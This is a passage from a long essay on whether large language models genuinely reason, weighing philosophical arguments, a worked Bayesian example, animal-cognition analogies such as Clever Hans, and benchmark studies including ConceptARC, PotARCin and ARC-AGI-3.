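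Chen and colleagues base their argument on how we judge each other. Nobody looks inside another person's head to check for understanding, they argue; "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous. No single test is conclusive, but the evidence accumulates, and they see no reason to treat machines differently. Erika Johnson, who writes for the University of California San Diego, where the four worked together, describes the three levels of evidence they use. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think leading LLMs have reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third.

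The argument for judging understanding by behaviour is persuasive because people already judge each other this way. A teacher who hears a pupil explain a proof, answer a follow-up question and use the same idea on another problem will say that the pupil understands the proof. If an LLM does all that and the teacher still asks for evidence about its internal workings, the teacher seems to be applying a double standard.

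*Nature* printed a short reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who also published a longer version. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they object partly that companies train systems to do well on benchmarks, so high scores may not carry over to the real world. They also argue more generally that similar behaviour can come from fundamentally different processes, as psychologists learned from studying animals and people. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people from those without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this doesn't show that the pigeons could reason abstractly or apply what they had learned outside the task.

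The pigeon example is a good one because the birds weren't just remembering pictures. They had learned something general enough to work on new ones, though it was still much less than a person's idea of a person. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that similar behaviour on its own gives "no insight" into whether the underlying process supports abilities such as judgement and error correction. This doesn't follow. Smoke is evidence of fire in most buildings, even though a stage machine can also produce it. Behaviour would give no insight only if a system without judgement were just as likely to behave that way as a system with it.

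Quattrociocchi and colleagues' main evidence about LLMs is a study in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. They report that the models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, whereas the models still gave confident verdicts. Gilestro draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same study. He points out that the models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while the non-expert human participants did no better than chance. He objects that the study treated the models' better performance as an illusion of knowledge and the people's worse performance as merely a different method.

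Both sides are partly right, since a system can be right more often than most people and also be worse at noticing when it should be unsure. But the example doesn't support the claim that behaviour gives no insight, because the difference in confidence was itself a difference in behaviour. Researchers found it by looking at more than the final verdicts.

Some of the disagreement also comes from the question itself. *Turing cycles*, another response to the Comment, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI may have it in one sense but not in another. Reasoning is a narrower category, but as the egg problem showed, it still covers several abilities.

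### Does it matter how a system was built?

Chen and colleagues suspect that people are biased if they accept an inference from behaviour for a human but reject it for a machine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave perhaps the best answer in a comment under the Daily Nous article. He says that when we call someone intelligent, we are choosing the best explanation of how they behave, and we should use everything we know to choose it. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. But a shopper who learns that many people have been making convincing fake fruit, and that some of it may be on the shelf, should no longer trust a glance. In the same way, we should consider that a person's answers come from a brain much like our own and that engineers built the LLM.

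We apply this rule to people too. In a story of Block's, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Anyone who finds out will stop admiring Jones's chess, even though his moves are as good as before, and it would be odd to call this bias against him.

So knowing how something works can rightly weaken an inference from its behaviour. But we know different things about Jones and an LLM. We know where each of Jones's moves came from, and that none came from his own thinking about chess. When we know that developers trained a network to predict text, we know how it got its abilities but not what it does when someone asks it to add. Maudlin doesn't address this difference. He says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that LLMs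 are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* about the same Comment, goes further than Maudlin. He calls the symmetry between people and LLMs "fictitious". He argues that scientists formed the concept of intelligence from human beings and don't fully know how the human mind produces behaviour. But they know how LLMs work, because people designed them to predict tokens by statistical optimisation. Vannacci thinks this already explains everything LLMs do, so there is no need to mention understanding. In his view, to establish that LLMs have general intelligence, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism couldn't fully account for.

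It is hard to see how any machine could meet that standard. An LLM that reasoned would do so by predicting tokens, so that mechanism would explain its reasoning as completely as it explains everything else the LLM does. "Known" is also too strong a word. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the Comment, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful".

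*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025; two of the four work at Google) examines this type of argument. It argues that an explanation from training or mechanism makes talk of reasoning unnecessary only if it meets two conditions. It must compete with the explanation it is supposed to replace, so that nobody can accept both, and it must be the better of the two.

Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that explaining a model's output as next-token prediction usually competes with explaining it as reasoning. A neuroscientist can explain why someone reached for an umbrella by describing nerve cells, and it can still be true that she reached for it because she thought it would rain. Similarly, "it predicts the next token" and "it reasons" may describe one event at two levels. Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that predicting the next token is a very large collection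 of tasks. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to do something that looks a lot like a logic exercise. A network might fail to learn logic from such examples, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that it will fail.

Grzankowski and colleagues also doubt that the explanation from training is better, even though it is simpler. Someone can say "it was only predicting tokens" after any output, right or wrong, so the explanation doesn't predict which problems the model will solve. A sceptic may answer that it does predict that the model will stumble when a tester changes the details of a familiar problem. They reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. A model trained to predict tokens might match such patterns, or it might have learned a general method.

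Critics also argue that a system with the wrong history cannot understand at all. Grzankowski and colleagues put the parrot paper's argument about communicative intent in this group. They reply that a network might learn to represent people's intentions, either because this helps it predict what people write or because of later training in which people rate its answers. They call it "plausible" that models do this but don't show that they do. But a critic who says that a certain history is necessary also needs an argument, and cognitive science is rarely settled enough to supply one.

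They concede that if an LLM writes that it is in pain, its training on human descriptions of pain may well explain the sentence completely, and in a way that does compete with the model's actually feeling pain. Reasoning seems to be different because there isn't always an answer to copy. A model can produce the words "my head hurts" by imitating people who wrote them, whether or not anything hurts. It can also produce the answer to a well-known puzzle that way. But it can't copy the answer to a truly new problem, so it has to work it out somehow, even if critics don't like the method.

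Grzankowski and colleagues therefore seem right that training history doesn't refute the claim that a model reasons, and Maudlin seems right that it can legitimately make the claim less likely. How much less likely depends on the case. Training on most of the web makes it much easier for a model to answer a familiar question without reasoning, but only a little easier if the question is unlike anything on the web.

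Gilestro offers an opposing thought experiment in which the same network arrives on an alien probe, with no indication of how it was made. He expects that many people would be more willing to call it intelligent. He doesn't conclude that they would be irrational, and he accepts that how a system was built is evidence about it. He asks how much this evidence should count once researchers have more results from tests and from studying the network's internals. We can extend his story by supposing that scientists then found that the network's makers had trained it on a billion alien conversations. The scientists should become somewhat less impressed with its small talk, but they would have no reason to change their minds about a correct proof of a theorem that appeared nowhere in those conversations.

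### Two researchers and two tests

An invented example shows how two careful people can see the same results and reach very different conclusions. Researchers A and B both put the chance that a model reasons at 50%. For simplicity, assume that a model either reasons or doesn't, and that once we know which, knowing its result on one test doesn't help us predict its result on another.

The model passes a first test. Both researchers think a model that reasons would pass it 90% of the time. A believes the problems are new and that a model that doesn't reason would pass only 10% of the time. B has seen many similar problems on the web and thinks such a model would pass 80% of the time.

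If 100 of 200 models reason, A's figures imply that 90 of the reasoners and 10 of the others will pass. Of the 100 models that pass, 90 are reasoners, so A is now 90% confident. B's figures imply that 90 reasoners and 80 others will pass. Only 90 of those 170, or 53%, are reasoners. B's confidence has barely risen from 50%, because almost any model would have passed.

The researchers then change the problems and test the model again, and this time it fails. Both expected a model that doesn't reason to fail 90% of the time. But A thinks the new wording is confusing enough that a reasoner would fail half the time, whereas B thinks the changes are trivial and a reasoner would fail only 10% of the time. Of A's 90 remaining reasoners, 45 fail, as do 9 of the 10 others, so A puts the chance that the model reasons at 45 in 54, or 83%. Of B's 90 remaining reasoners, only 9 fail, along with 72 of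 the 80 others, so B puts the chance at 9 in 81, or 11%.

| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a reasoner passes the first test | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that a non-reasoner passes it | 10% | 80% |
| **Confidence after the pass** | **90%** | **53%** |
| Chance that a reasoner fails the varied test | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that a non-reasoner fails it | 90% | 90% |
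| **Confidence after the failure** | **83%** | **11%** |

A and B started with the same opinion, saw the same two results and made no arithmetic mistakes, so their disagreement comes entirely from what they assumed about the tests. More results of the same kind would increase their disagreement, because each would interpret the new results as they did the first two.

A and B both used Bayes' theorem. They multiplied the odds that the model reasons by a ratio: the chance of the result if the model reasons, divided by the chance of the result if it doesn't. For the pass, that ratio is 9 for A (0.9 ÷ 0.1) and about 1.1 for B (0.9 ÷ 0.8). For the failure, it is about 0.56 for A and 0.11 for B. Both started with even odds. After both tests, A's odds are 5 to 1 in favour of reasoning, and B's are 8 to 1 against.

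Gilestro also uses Bayes' theorem, but he puts what researchers know about a system's training and internal workings into the starting figure. A and B both started at 50% and still disagreed, so settling on the right starting figure, as his approach suggests they should, may not be enough to make them agree. Even if B had started at 90%, the same two results would have lowered B's figure to 53%, still well below the 83% that A reached from 50%. What B knows about the training data matters mostly because it affects how easily a model could pass the first test without reasoning.

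Researchers can check these assumptions, at least roughly. They could give the first test to a simple program that everyone agrees doesn't reason, such as one that finds the most similar problem on the web and swaps in the new numbers. If it passes 75% of the time, A can't defend the 10% figure. They could also give the varied test to people who are good at such problems. If half of them fail, B should stop calling the changes trivial. Both checks are imperfect because other models may use better shortcuts than the simple program, and wording that confuses people may not affect a network's answers. Still, researchers can narrow the disagreement by designing tests with these checks in mind.

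The example also makes one kind of bias easier to spot. A's assumptions make the pass impressive and the failure excusable, while B's do the reverse. Each assumption may be reasonable by itself, but someone who always finds that the tests a model passes are hard and the ones it fails are unfair has probably chosen assumptions to fit a conclusion they already held. The same applies to someone who always finds the passed tests easy and the failed ones fair.

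### Who has to prove what

When the results fit both readings, researchers often argue about which one to accept by default. Psychologists who study animals have had this argument for more than a century.

Their best-known rule is Morgan's canon, which the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. It tells researchers not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it just as well. Suppose a dog opens a garden gate by lifting the latch with its nose. It may understand how latches work, or it may once have bumped the latch by accident and repeated what worked. Under the canon, an observer should assume the dog learned by accident until an experiment rules that out. Applied to LLMs, the canon favours recall over reasoning when either would explain a model's answer. Researchers can still conclude that a model reasons, but they must first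 rule out the lower-level explanations.

It is hard to decide which explanation of a network's behaviour is the lower one. In an animal, recall may seem a lower faculty than calculation. But there are 810,000 ways to pair one three-digit number with another, so a system that added them from memory would have to store 810,000 answers, while the rule for adding and carrying digits fits into a few lines. Calculating with the rule is the higher faculty on Morgan's scale, yet the rule takes far less space to store. A network trained to predict a lot of text with limited storage might learn the rule for that reason. Morgan's ranking of faculties was meant for animals, so it doesn't help to choose between these explanations. Which one is more likely to be true depends on how training works.

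The canon also protects against only one type of mistake. According to Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, animal psychologists first worked hard to avoid crediting animals with human abilities they lacked, and only more recently began to worry about overlooking abilities animals do have. He thinks AI researchers have been slow to develop the second concern. For instance, critics complain that nobody can see how a neural network reaches a decision, and forget that human decisions are opaque too. Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for measuring other minds against an exaggerated picture of our own. He was writing about networks that recognise images and play games, and deliberately left out language.

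In 1999, the primatologist Frans de Waal used "anthropodenial" to name a related error, rejecting in advance any suggestion that animals have humanlike mental abilities. As Gilestro recounts, New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, bend wire to reach food and use one tool to fetch another. Sceptics attributed this first to instinct, then to conditioning, then to a narrow adaptation, and most took decades to accept that crows reason about causes. De Waal also used the appeal to simplicity against such denials, arguing that if two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that they have similar motives.

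This argument is weaker for LLMs because it relies on shared ancestry. A chimpanzee and a person inherited their brains from a common ancestor, so it would be surprising if they produced the same behaviour in quite different ways. An LLM shares no ancestor with us and behaves like us because developers trained it on what people wrote. Crows are only distantly related to us, but crows that bend wire haven't been trained on descriptions of people doing it. Human-like behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning in an LLM than in an ape or even a crow, though it would still be a mistake to dismiss it in advance.

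Experiments with bees suggest a better way to address the worry about copying. Gilestro, who studies insects, describes a 2017 study in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugary reward. When their turn came, the observers rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen the other bee move one further away. If they had only been copying, they would have chosen the further ball. The researchers had designed the experiment so that imitation and something more flexible would lead to different behaviour, which meant they didn't have to decide beforehand which explanation to favour.

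Gilestro's "mimicry trap" extends anthropodenial to machines. People are in the trap if they have decided beforehand that some kind of thing cannot have an ability, and then dismiss as imitation any behaviour that would count as evidence of it in anyone else, so that their opinion never has to change. His human example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. In 1772 eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her to decide whether the poetry could be her own, and concluded that it was. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no counterpart in arguments about LLMs.

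Gilestro proposes a "concession test" for sceptics. He asks them to suppose that LLMs keep improving at the pace of the last five years until they equal or surpass human experts on new problems. Sceptics must say in advance what measurable result would make them stop calling this mimicry, and that result must also count as evidence in a person or an animal. Gilestro doesn't claim that every doubt fails the test. He thinks there are serious objections about, for example, grounding (how words connect to things) and whether benchmarks measure what they should. He criticises people who can't say what would change their minds.

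The question is fair, but failing to answer it doesn't make a sceptic wrong. Jefferson had no good reason for his starting assumption, while LLM sceptics can at least point to facts about training, which Gilestro agrees are evidence. Some are also defending a view about what a word means, which no experiment was ever likely to overturn. Bender and Koller's position fails the concession test if only written answers count as evidence, but they say what a system trained only on text lacks rather than appealing to an invisible essence. Gilestro's definition of intelligence, the capacity to achieve goals in a wide range of environments through flexible behaviour, favours the other side. Block's toaster would satisfy a behavioural definition, and someone who rejects the toaster because of how it works is relying on a process that researchers could in principle inspect.

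The question also applies to researchers who credit LLMs with reasoning. They can blame any single failure on confusing wording, or on a gap between competence and performance (between having an ability and showing it on a given occasion), and they will sometimes be right. Gilestro partly recognises this, and proposes that researchers should now assume LLMs have functional intelligence and ask which failures would justify dropping that assumption. Researcher A expects even a good reasoner to fail the varied test half the time, so A would need to name a different test in advance, one that a reasoner should almost never fail.

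## Can a test tell reasoning from recall and shortcuts?

Early in the twentieth century, psychologists had to design a test of this kind for a horse. Clever Hans, who lived in Germany, answered questions by tapping his hoof and seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. Observers suspected that his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was secretly signalling to him, but Hans also performed when von Osten was away. A 1904 investigation judged his abilities genuine, according to Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay version of her lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Most biologists, psychologists and doctors were inclined to agree.

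The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* reports that Hans was right 89% of the time when von Osten knew the answer and stood in view, but only 6% of the time when von Osten didn't know it. Pfungst concluded that Hans was watching people for small signs that he should stop tapping. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* mentions head jerks and changes in body orientation. The questioners gave these signs unintentionally, and Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

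Until then, Hans's right answers had been poor evidence that he could add, because a horse that could read faces would also get sums right. Pfungst separated the two explanations by testing Hans on sums that von Osten didn't know. If Hans could add, he should still have been wrong only about 11% of the time, but he was wrong 94% of the time. If we treat those figures as the two explanations' predictions, one wrong answer in this test is about 8.5 times as likely from a face-reader as from a horse that can add, and two in a row are about 70 times as likely. After a few such answers, even people who began with very different opinions of Hans would have had to agree.

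The bumblebee experiment used the same general method, in which researchers name a rival explanation, work out what it predicts, and build a case where the two explanations predict different results. But this method can only rule out explanations that somebody has thought of. The 13 experts who examined Hans before Pfungst looked for deception and correctly found none.

Mitchell gives a more recent example. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill while a second puppet pushed it up or a third pushed it down. Almost all the babies later reached for the helper. The experimenters had ruled out several simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement. In 2012, a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When this team moved the bounce to the other scenes, babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber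 down. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

Mitchell says this kind of back-and-forth is common in psychology but rare in AI. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that even in psychology, too many animal studies still get through peer review without proper controls for accidental cues.

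### Three ways a right answer can mislead

An LLM can't pick up cues from a questioner's face, so critics have to look for other explanations of its correct answers. The best known is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) describes how OpenAI checked GPT-4 for contamination by searching the training data for matching stretches of text. This method misses questions that are very similar but not identical. Critics found that on one coding benchmark, GPT-4 did much better on problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones.

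Comparing a model's results on old and new programming problems is a control much like Pfungst's. A model that can program should do about equally well on both, but one that remembers solutions should do worse on the new problems. The comparison works only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. Even on questions it didn't see in training, a model may rely on approximate retrieval, in which it interpolates an answer from similar questions.

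A model can exploit a shortcut, an unintended regularity in the test, without having seen any of the questions. Mitchell describes an image classifier that identified malignant skin tumours partly by the presence of a ruler, which photographs of harmless tumours tended not to include. On a test of reasoning, answers containing the word "not" were more likely to be correct, and a language model used this pattern. New questions protect well against contamination, but not against shortcuts if the same people write them in the same way. A better control breaks the regularity, for instance by photographing harmless tumours next to rulers.

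Even a test with no leaked questions and no shortcuts can measure less than its name suggests. Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the general ability it is meant to measure. Suppose an LLM could solve every possible problem about boxes of eggs. It would have a general method for egg problems, but calling a test of those problems "mathematical reasoning" would imply that the test also measures how well the LLM solves other kinds of problems.

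This risk is especially high with exams designed for people. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did very well on the Uniform Bar Exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. The exam can leave out many skills a lawyer needs, such as noticing when a client's story doesn't make sense, because people who can pass it usually have those skills to some degree. An LLM learned the law in a very different way, so nobody can assume that one that passes the exam has them too.

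After a business school professor gave ChatGPT an A+ for its answer to an exam question, Mitchell wrote another question testing the same concept, and ChatGPT's response was incoherent. One failure is no better as evidence than one success, so larger controlled studies are more convincing. One researcher gave GPT-4 40 tasks that psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. GPT-4 solved nearly all of them. Other researchers then systematically varied such tasks and concluded that GPT-4 and similar models were relying on "shallow heuristics".

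### A dispute over the alphabet

In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu published a paper on emergent analogical reasoning that started several rounds of dispute. They compared GPT-3 with people on four sets of analogy problems, and GPT-3 did better on three and nearly as well on the fourth. One set used strings of letters, with questions such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" The usual answer is pqrt, because the last letter moves on by one.

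This showed that GPT-3 could solve those problems in that form at about a human level, but it couldn't show how far the ability extended. Letter-string analogies had been in print since the 1980s, and the ordinary alphabet must be one of the most common sequences in any training data. So a sceptic could suspect that GPT-3 had learned what tends to follow "pqr" rather than how to apply the relation in one string to another.

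Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested that suspicion by changing the alphabet. In some problems they shuffled some of the letters, and in others they replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. They told the solver the new order each time. Suppose the alphabet now begins a, b, c, e, d, f and then continues as usual. If ghi changes to ghj, then abc should change to abe, because e now follows c. A solver that relies on the familiar alphabet will answer abd.

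People did about as well on these problems as on the originals. The GPT models, which included successors to GPT-3, did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell also varied two of the other problem sets, one of digit grids and one of short stories, and found the same pattern in most cases. Their results established that the models' success depended partly on familiar material, but not that the models had no ability to draw analogies.

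Webb and colleagues objected that the new alphabets tested counting as well as analogy. Solving the shuffled version requires finding a letter's place in an unfamiliar list and moving along it by the right number of steps. An LLM might correctly identify that the last letter should advance by one but still miscount. If counting is the obstacle, a model that can write and run a short program to do the counting should succeed, and Webb and colleagues say that one did.

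If they are right, failure on the shuffled alphabet is weak evidence against an ability to draw analogies. The program can find the letter after c, but the model still has to work out that the analogy requires that letter. The reply gives less support to the original claim, because a result for a model with a programming tool doesn't show what GPT-3 could do by itself in 2023. People also solved problems in the new alphabets without a tool. Researchers could further separate the two explanations by asking a model only which letter follows c in the new alphabet. If it answers such questions reliably but still fails the analogies, counting isn't the main problem.

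These results are little evidence about current models, which are far more capable than GPT-3. The dispute is still instructive because each side found a gap in the other's test. A model could solve the original problems because they were familiar, and could fail the altered ones because it counted poorly.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Researchers have had a similar argument about a harder set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only very basic concepts, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. In late 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 88% right on its high-effort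 setting, and Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough".

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, examined whether reasoning models solve such puzzles using the concepts Chollet had in mind. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. Each model had to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words.

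In one ARC puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 stated it correctly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. Models usually get ARC puzzles as text, with an arbitrary number for each colour (0 for black, 1 for blue and so on). Gemini's rule happened to fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In other puzzles, rules of this kind gave the right answer.

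The table shows the results when the models got the puzzles as text and could run Python code. The last three columns cover correct grids only.

| | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended or wrong rule | Rule missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 7% | 19% |

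In Mitchell's summary, models that produced a correct grid stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The 90% excludes human rules the team couldn't classify. If everyone who gave those rules had used an unintended one, the human figure would be 74%, about the same as the models'. That is unlikely, since people can solve a puzzle properly and then describe it badly, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

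The comparison is also uneven because the people saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have used the colour numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they saw only numbers. They answer that others had credited models with humanlike abstraction because of high scores on this same text version, and that the stated rules cast doubt on that inference even if people would use similar shortcuts.

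They object to the claim of *humanlike* reasoning. They don't regard a rule as incorrect if it fits the examples in an unintended way. Sorting objects by size and colour number is arguably reasoning, though of an odd kind. It is less useful than the intended rule because it may stop working if the colours change. All of this assumes that the models used the rules they stated. The stated rule matched the model's own grid in over 90% of the cases the team examined, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the model used the rule to produce the grid.

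When the models saw pictures, their scores instead understated how often they found the rule. o3 produced the right grid 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. For Gemini the figures were 6% and 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place. Psychologists would call this a difference between competence and performance, because the models had found the rule but couldn't carry it out. Without Python, o3 got 6% of the picture puzzles right. Python made almost no difference to its score on the text versions, so it probably helped mainly with reading the pictures.

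In a small follow-up with some bearing on the alphabet dispute, the team gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the original ARC puzzles but replaced each digit with a symbol, such as ! for 0 and ? for 1. This doesn't add any counting, and the choice of characters shouldn't matter to a solver who has grasped the rule. In two runs, the score fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. The team concluded that training on ARC had fitted GPT-5.2 too closely to the usual digits. Alternatively, rows of symbols may split into tokens less neatly than rows of digits, which would make the grids harder to read. Either way, GPT-5.2 still solved most of the puzzles in the unfamiliar format, which is hard to attribute to familiarity with the digits.

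### Five uses of one rule

Mitchell lists two papers on this subject as due to appear at NeurIPS 2026, the ConceptARC study and *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026). *PotARCin* starts from the idea that someone who has really learned a rule can use it in several ways. Its benchmark is named after "Potemkin understanding", a term other researchers coined for when a model passes a test that would show understanding in a person, but fails closely related questions that someone who understood would get right.

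In one ARC puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has a single grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row in the answer. The standard test gives the model a new grid to colour in. PotARCin adds five tasks:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
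- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

Five leading models of early 2026 scored between 63% and 89% on the standard test of 400 public ARC puzzles. They passed all five extra tasks on 21% to 58% of those puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles that the team wrote.

All-or-nothing scoring accounts for much of these large drops, as it does for many emergent abilities. GPT-5.4 passed each of the five tasks between 74% and 85% of the time. If its successes were independent, it would have passed all five on 34% of the puzzles, but it did so on 47%. A person who passed each task 73% of the time, the human score on ConceptARC, would likewise pass all five only about 21% of the time if the results were independent. The team didn't measure how often people pass all five, so we can't tell whether the models fall short of a human standard.

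Beger and colleagues measured how much the variety of tasks added, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. Giving it the five different tasks once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for giving it a single task five times. Without the task of inventing a pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore came from asking more often rather than from asking in different ways.

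They also report that models "frequently contradict their own formalized rule". When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its program agreed with its wrong answer only 21% of the time. This low figure is unsurprising, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The frequency of these errors is more informative. When it had written a correct program, GPT-5.4 misjudged 90 of 3,185 pairs, or about 3%, and failed to invent a valid pair in 113 of 639 attempts, or 18%. The model attempted each task in a fresh conversation and couldn't consult its program, so these errors may be closer to carelessness than to a lack of understanding.

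The rankings are stronger evidence that the standard score leaves something out. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 on the standard test, 73% to 63%, but Kimi passed all five extra tasks nearly twice as often, 39% to 21%. Combining five tasks affects both models' scores, so it can't explain why their order changed. Kimi probably has the better grasp of the rules, despite its lower standard score.

The new puzzles also lowered the standard scores. GPT-5.4 fell from 84% to 31%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 88% to 64%. The models may have practised on the public puzzles. Beger and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on them and that the others probably had similar exposure. But the team also thinks the new puzzles are harder. Following Pfungst's method, researchers could give both sets to people who have never seen either. If people do about equally well on both, practice is the better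 explanation. So far, the team has checked only that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle.

### One model, two scores

The dispute continues even when scores are close to perfect. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC competitions, released ARC-AGI-3. It replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the aim and the rules by trial and error. People can solve all the games, but the best AI model at the time scored about 0.5%. That September, the Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one software setup and 99.9% with another.

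The setup, or harness, is the program that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. The Foundation's Standard harness treats models from all companies alike, and the Foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons. The other harness includes features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the material a model can take into account at one time. A long game can produce more material than fits, so some has to be left out. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", while the Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was an artificial general intelligence.

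Someone who credits the model can compare the second harness to a detective's notebook, which records clues but doesn't solve the case. On this view, the lower score reflects a limit on performance, like the poor counting that Webb and colleagues blame for errors in the alphabet problems. A sceptic can reply that deciding what to remember is part of learning an unfamiliar game. If OpenAI's engineers built a good method for this into the software, they deserve some of the credit for the extra 37 points.

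Researchers could partly settle this by also running other models, including much weaker ones, with the same context features. If a weak model came close to 100%, the harness would account for most of the high score. If it still scored near zero, the features would help only a model that could already work out the games. A near-zero score wouldn't fully support those who credit Astra, because OpenAI may have fitted the features to it in particular, but it would rule out the idea that the software solves the games by itself.

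Which score to quote also depends on the claim. A customer buying the whole system can reasonably care about the 99.9%, but the 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. Even the lower score is more than a hundred times the best score of six months earlier, so the choice of harness alone can't explain the progress. But neither score shows whether the progress came from a more general ability to learn or from training on many similar games, which is a new version of the usual question about recall.

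### What better tests cannot rule out

Mitchell has turned the lessons of Clever Hans and the baby experiments into six principles for testing AI systems:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human.
2. Be sceptical of hypotheses, including your own, and design controls for rival explanations.
3. Vary the test questions to see whether the ability holds up.
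4. Be curious about how the system produces its answers.
5. Consider whether a failure reflects missing competence or only poor performance.
6. Study the errors, and welcome negative results.

These principles would improve most AI research, which often reports only a single accuracy figure. They could also improve the work of sceptics. The second principle applies to the claim that GPT-5.2 did worse with symbols because it had overfitted to digits, and Webb and colleagues based their reply to Mitchell herself on the fifth.

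Researchers need to apply the fifth principle carefully, though, because they can use it to excuse any failure. Mitchell defines a performance failure as one that comes from "unrelated task requirements", but people disagree about what is unrelated. For example, they could disagree about whether counting is part of solving a letter analogy, or whether remembering earlier moves is part of learning a game. Researchers would have to settle this before they see the results.

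Varying the questions cannot rule out every kind of recall either. Block's lookup machine would pass any written variation, and a real system may have enough stored templates to handle all the variations in a particular study. Each new kind of variation that a model passes makes stored templates a less likely explanation, but not an impossible one. Only the fourth principle could reveal that Block's machine was using recall, and in the ConceptARC study, applying that principle meant reading the rules the models stated. Such statements are also output from the same model, and Mitchell calls them "only a first approximation" to an explanation of why a model gave its answer.

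Good controls can also become less effective over time. Pfungst could repeat his experiment because Hans couldn't learn from published accounts of it. But LLM developers train models on text from the web, and Beger and colleagues have put the P-ARC puzzles online with their rules and solutions. This lets other researchers check the work, but it also means that a high score on P-ARC in a few years will be weaker evidence of reasoning than the same score today.

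## Does failure on a simple puzzle show that a model cannot reason?

A student who understands long division may fail a test because she is too nervous to think, and one who doesn't may pass by copying from a neighbour. The first student has competence without performance, and the second has the reverse. Controls like Pfungst's detect the copying but not the nervous student's competence.

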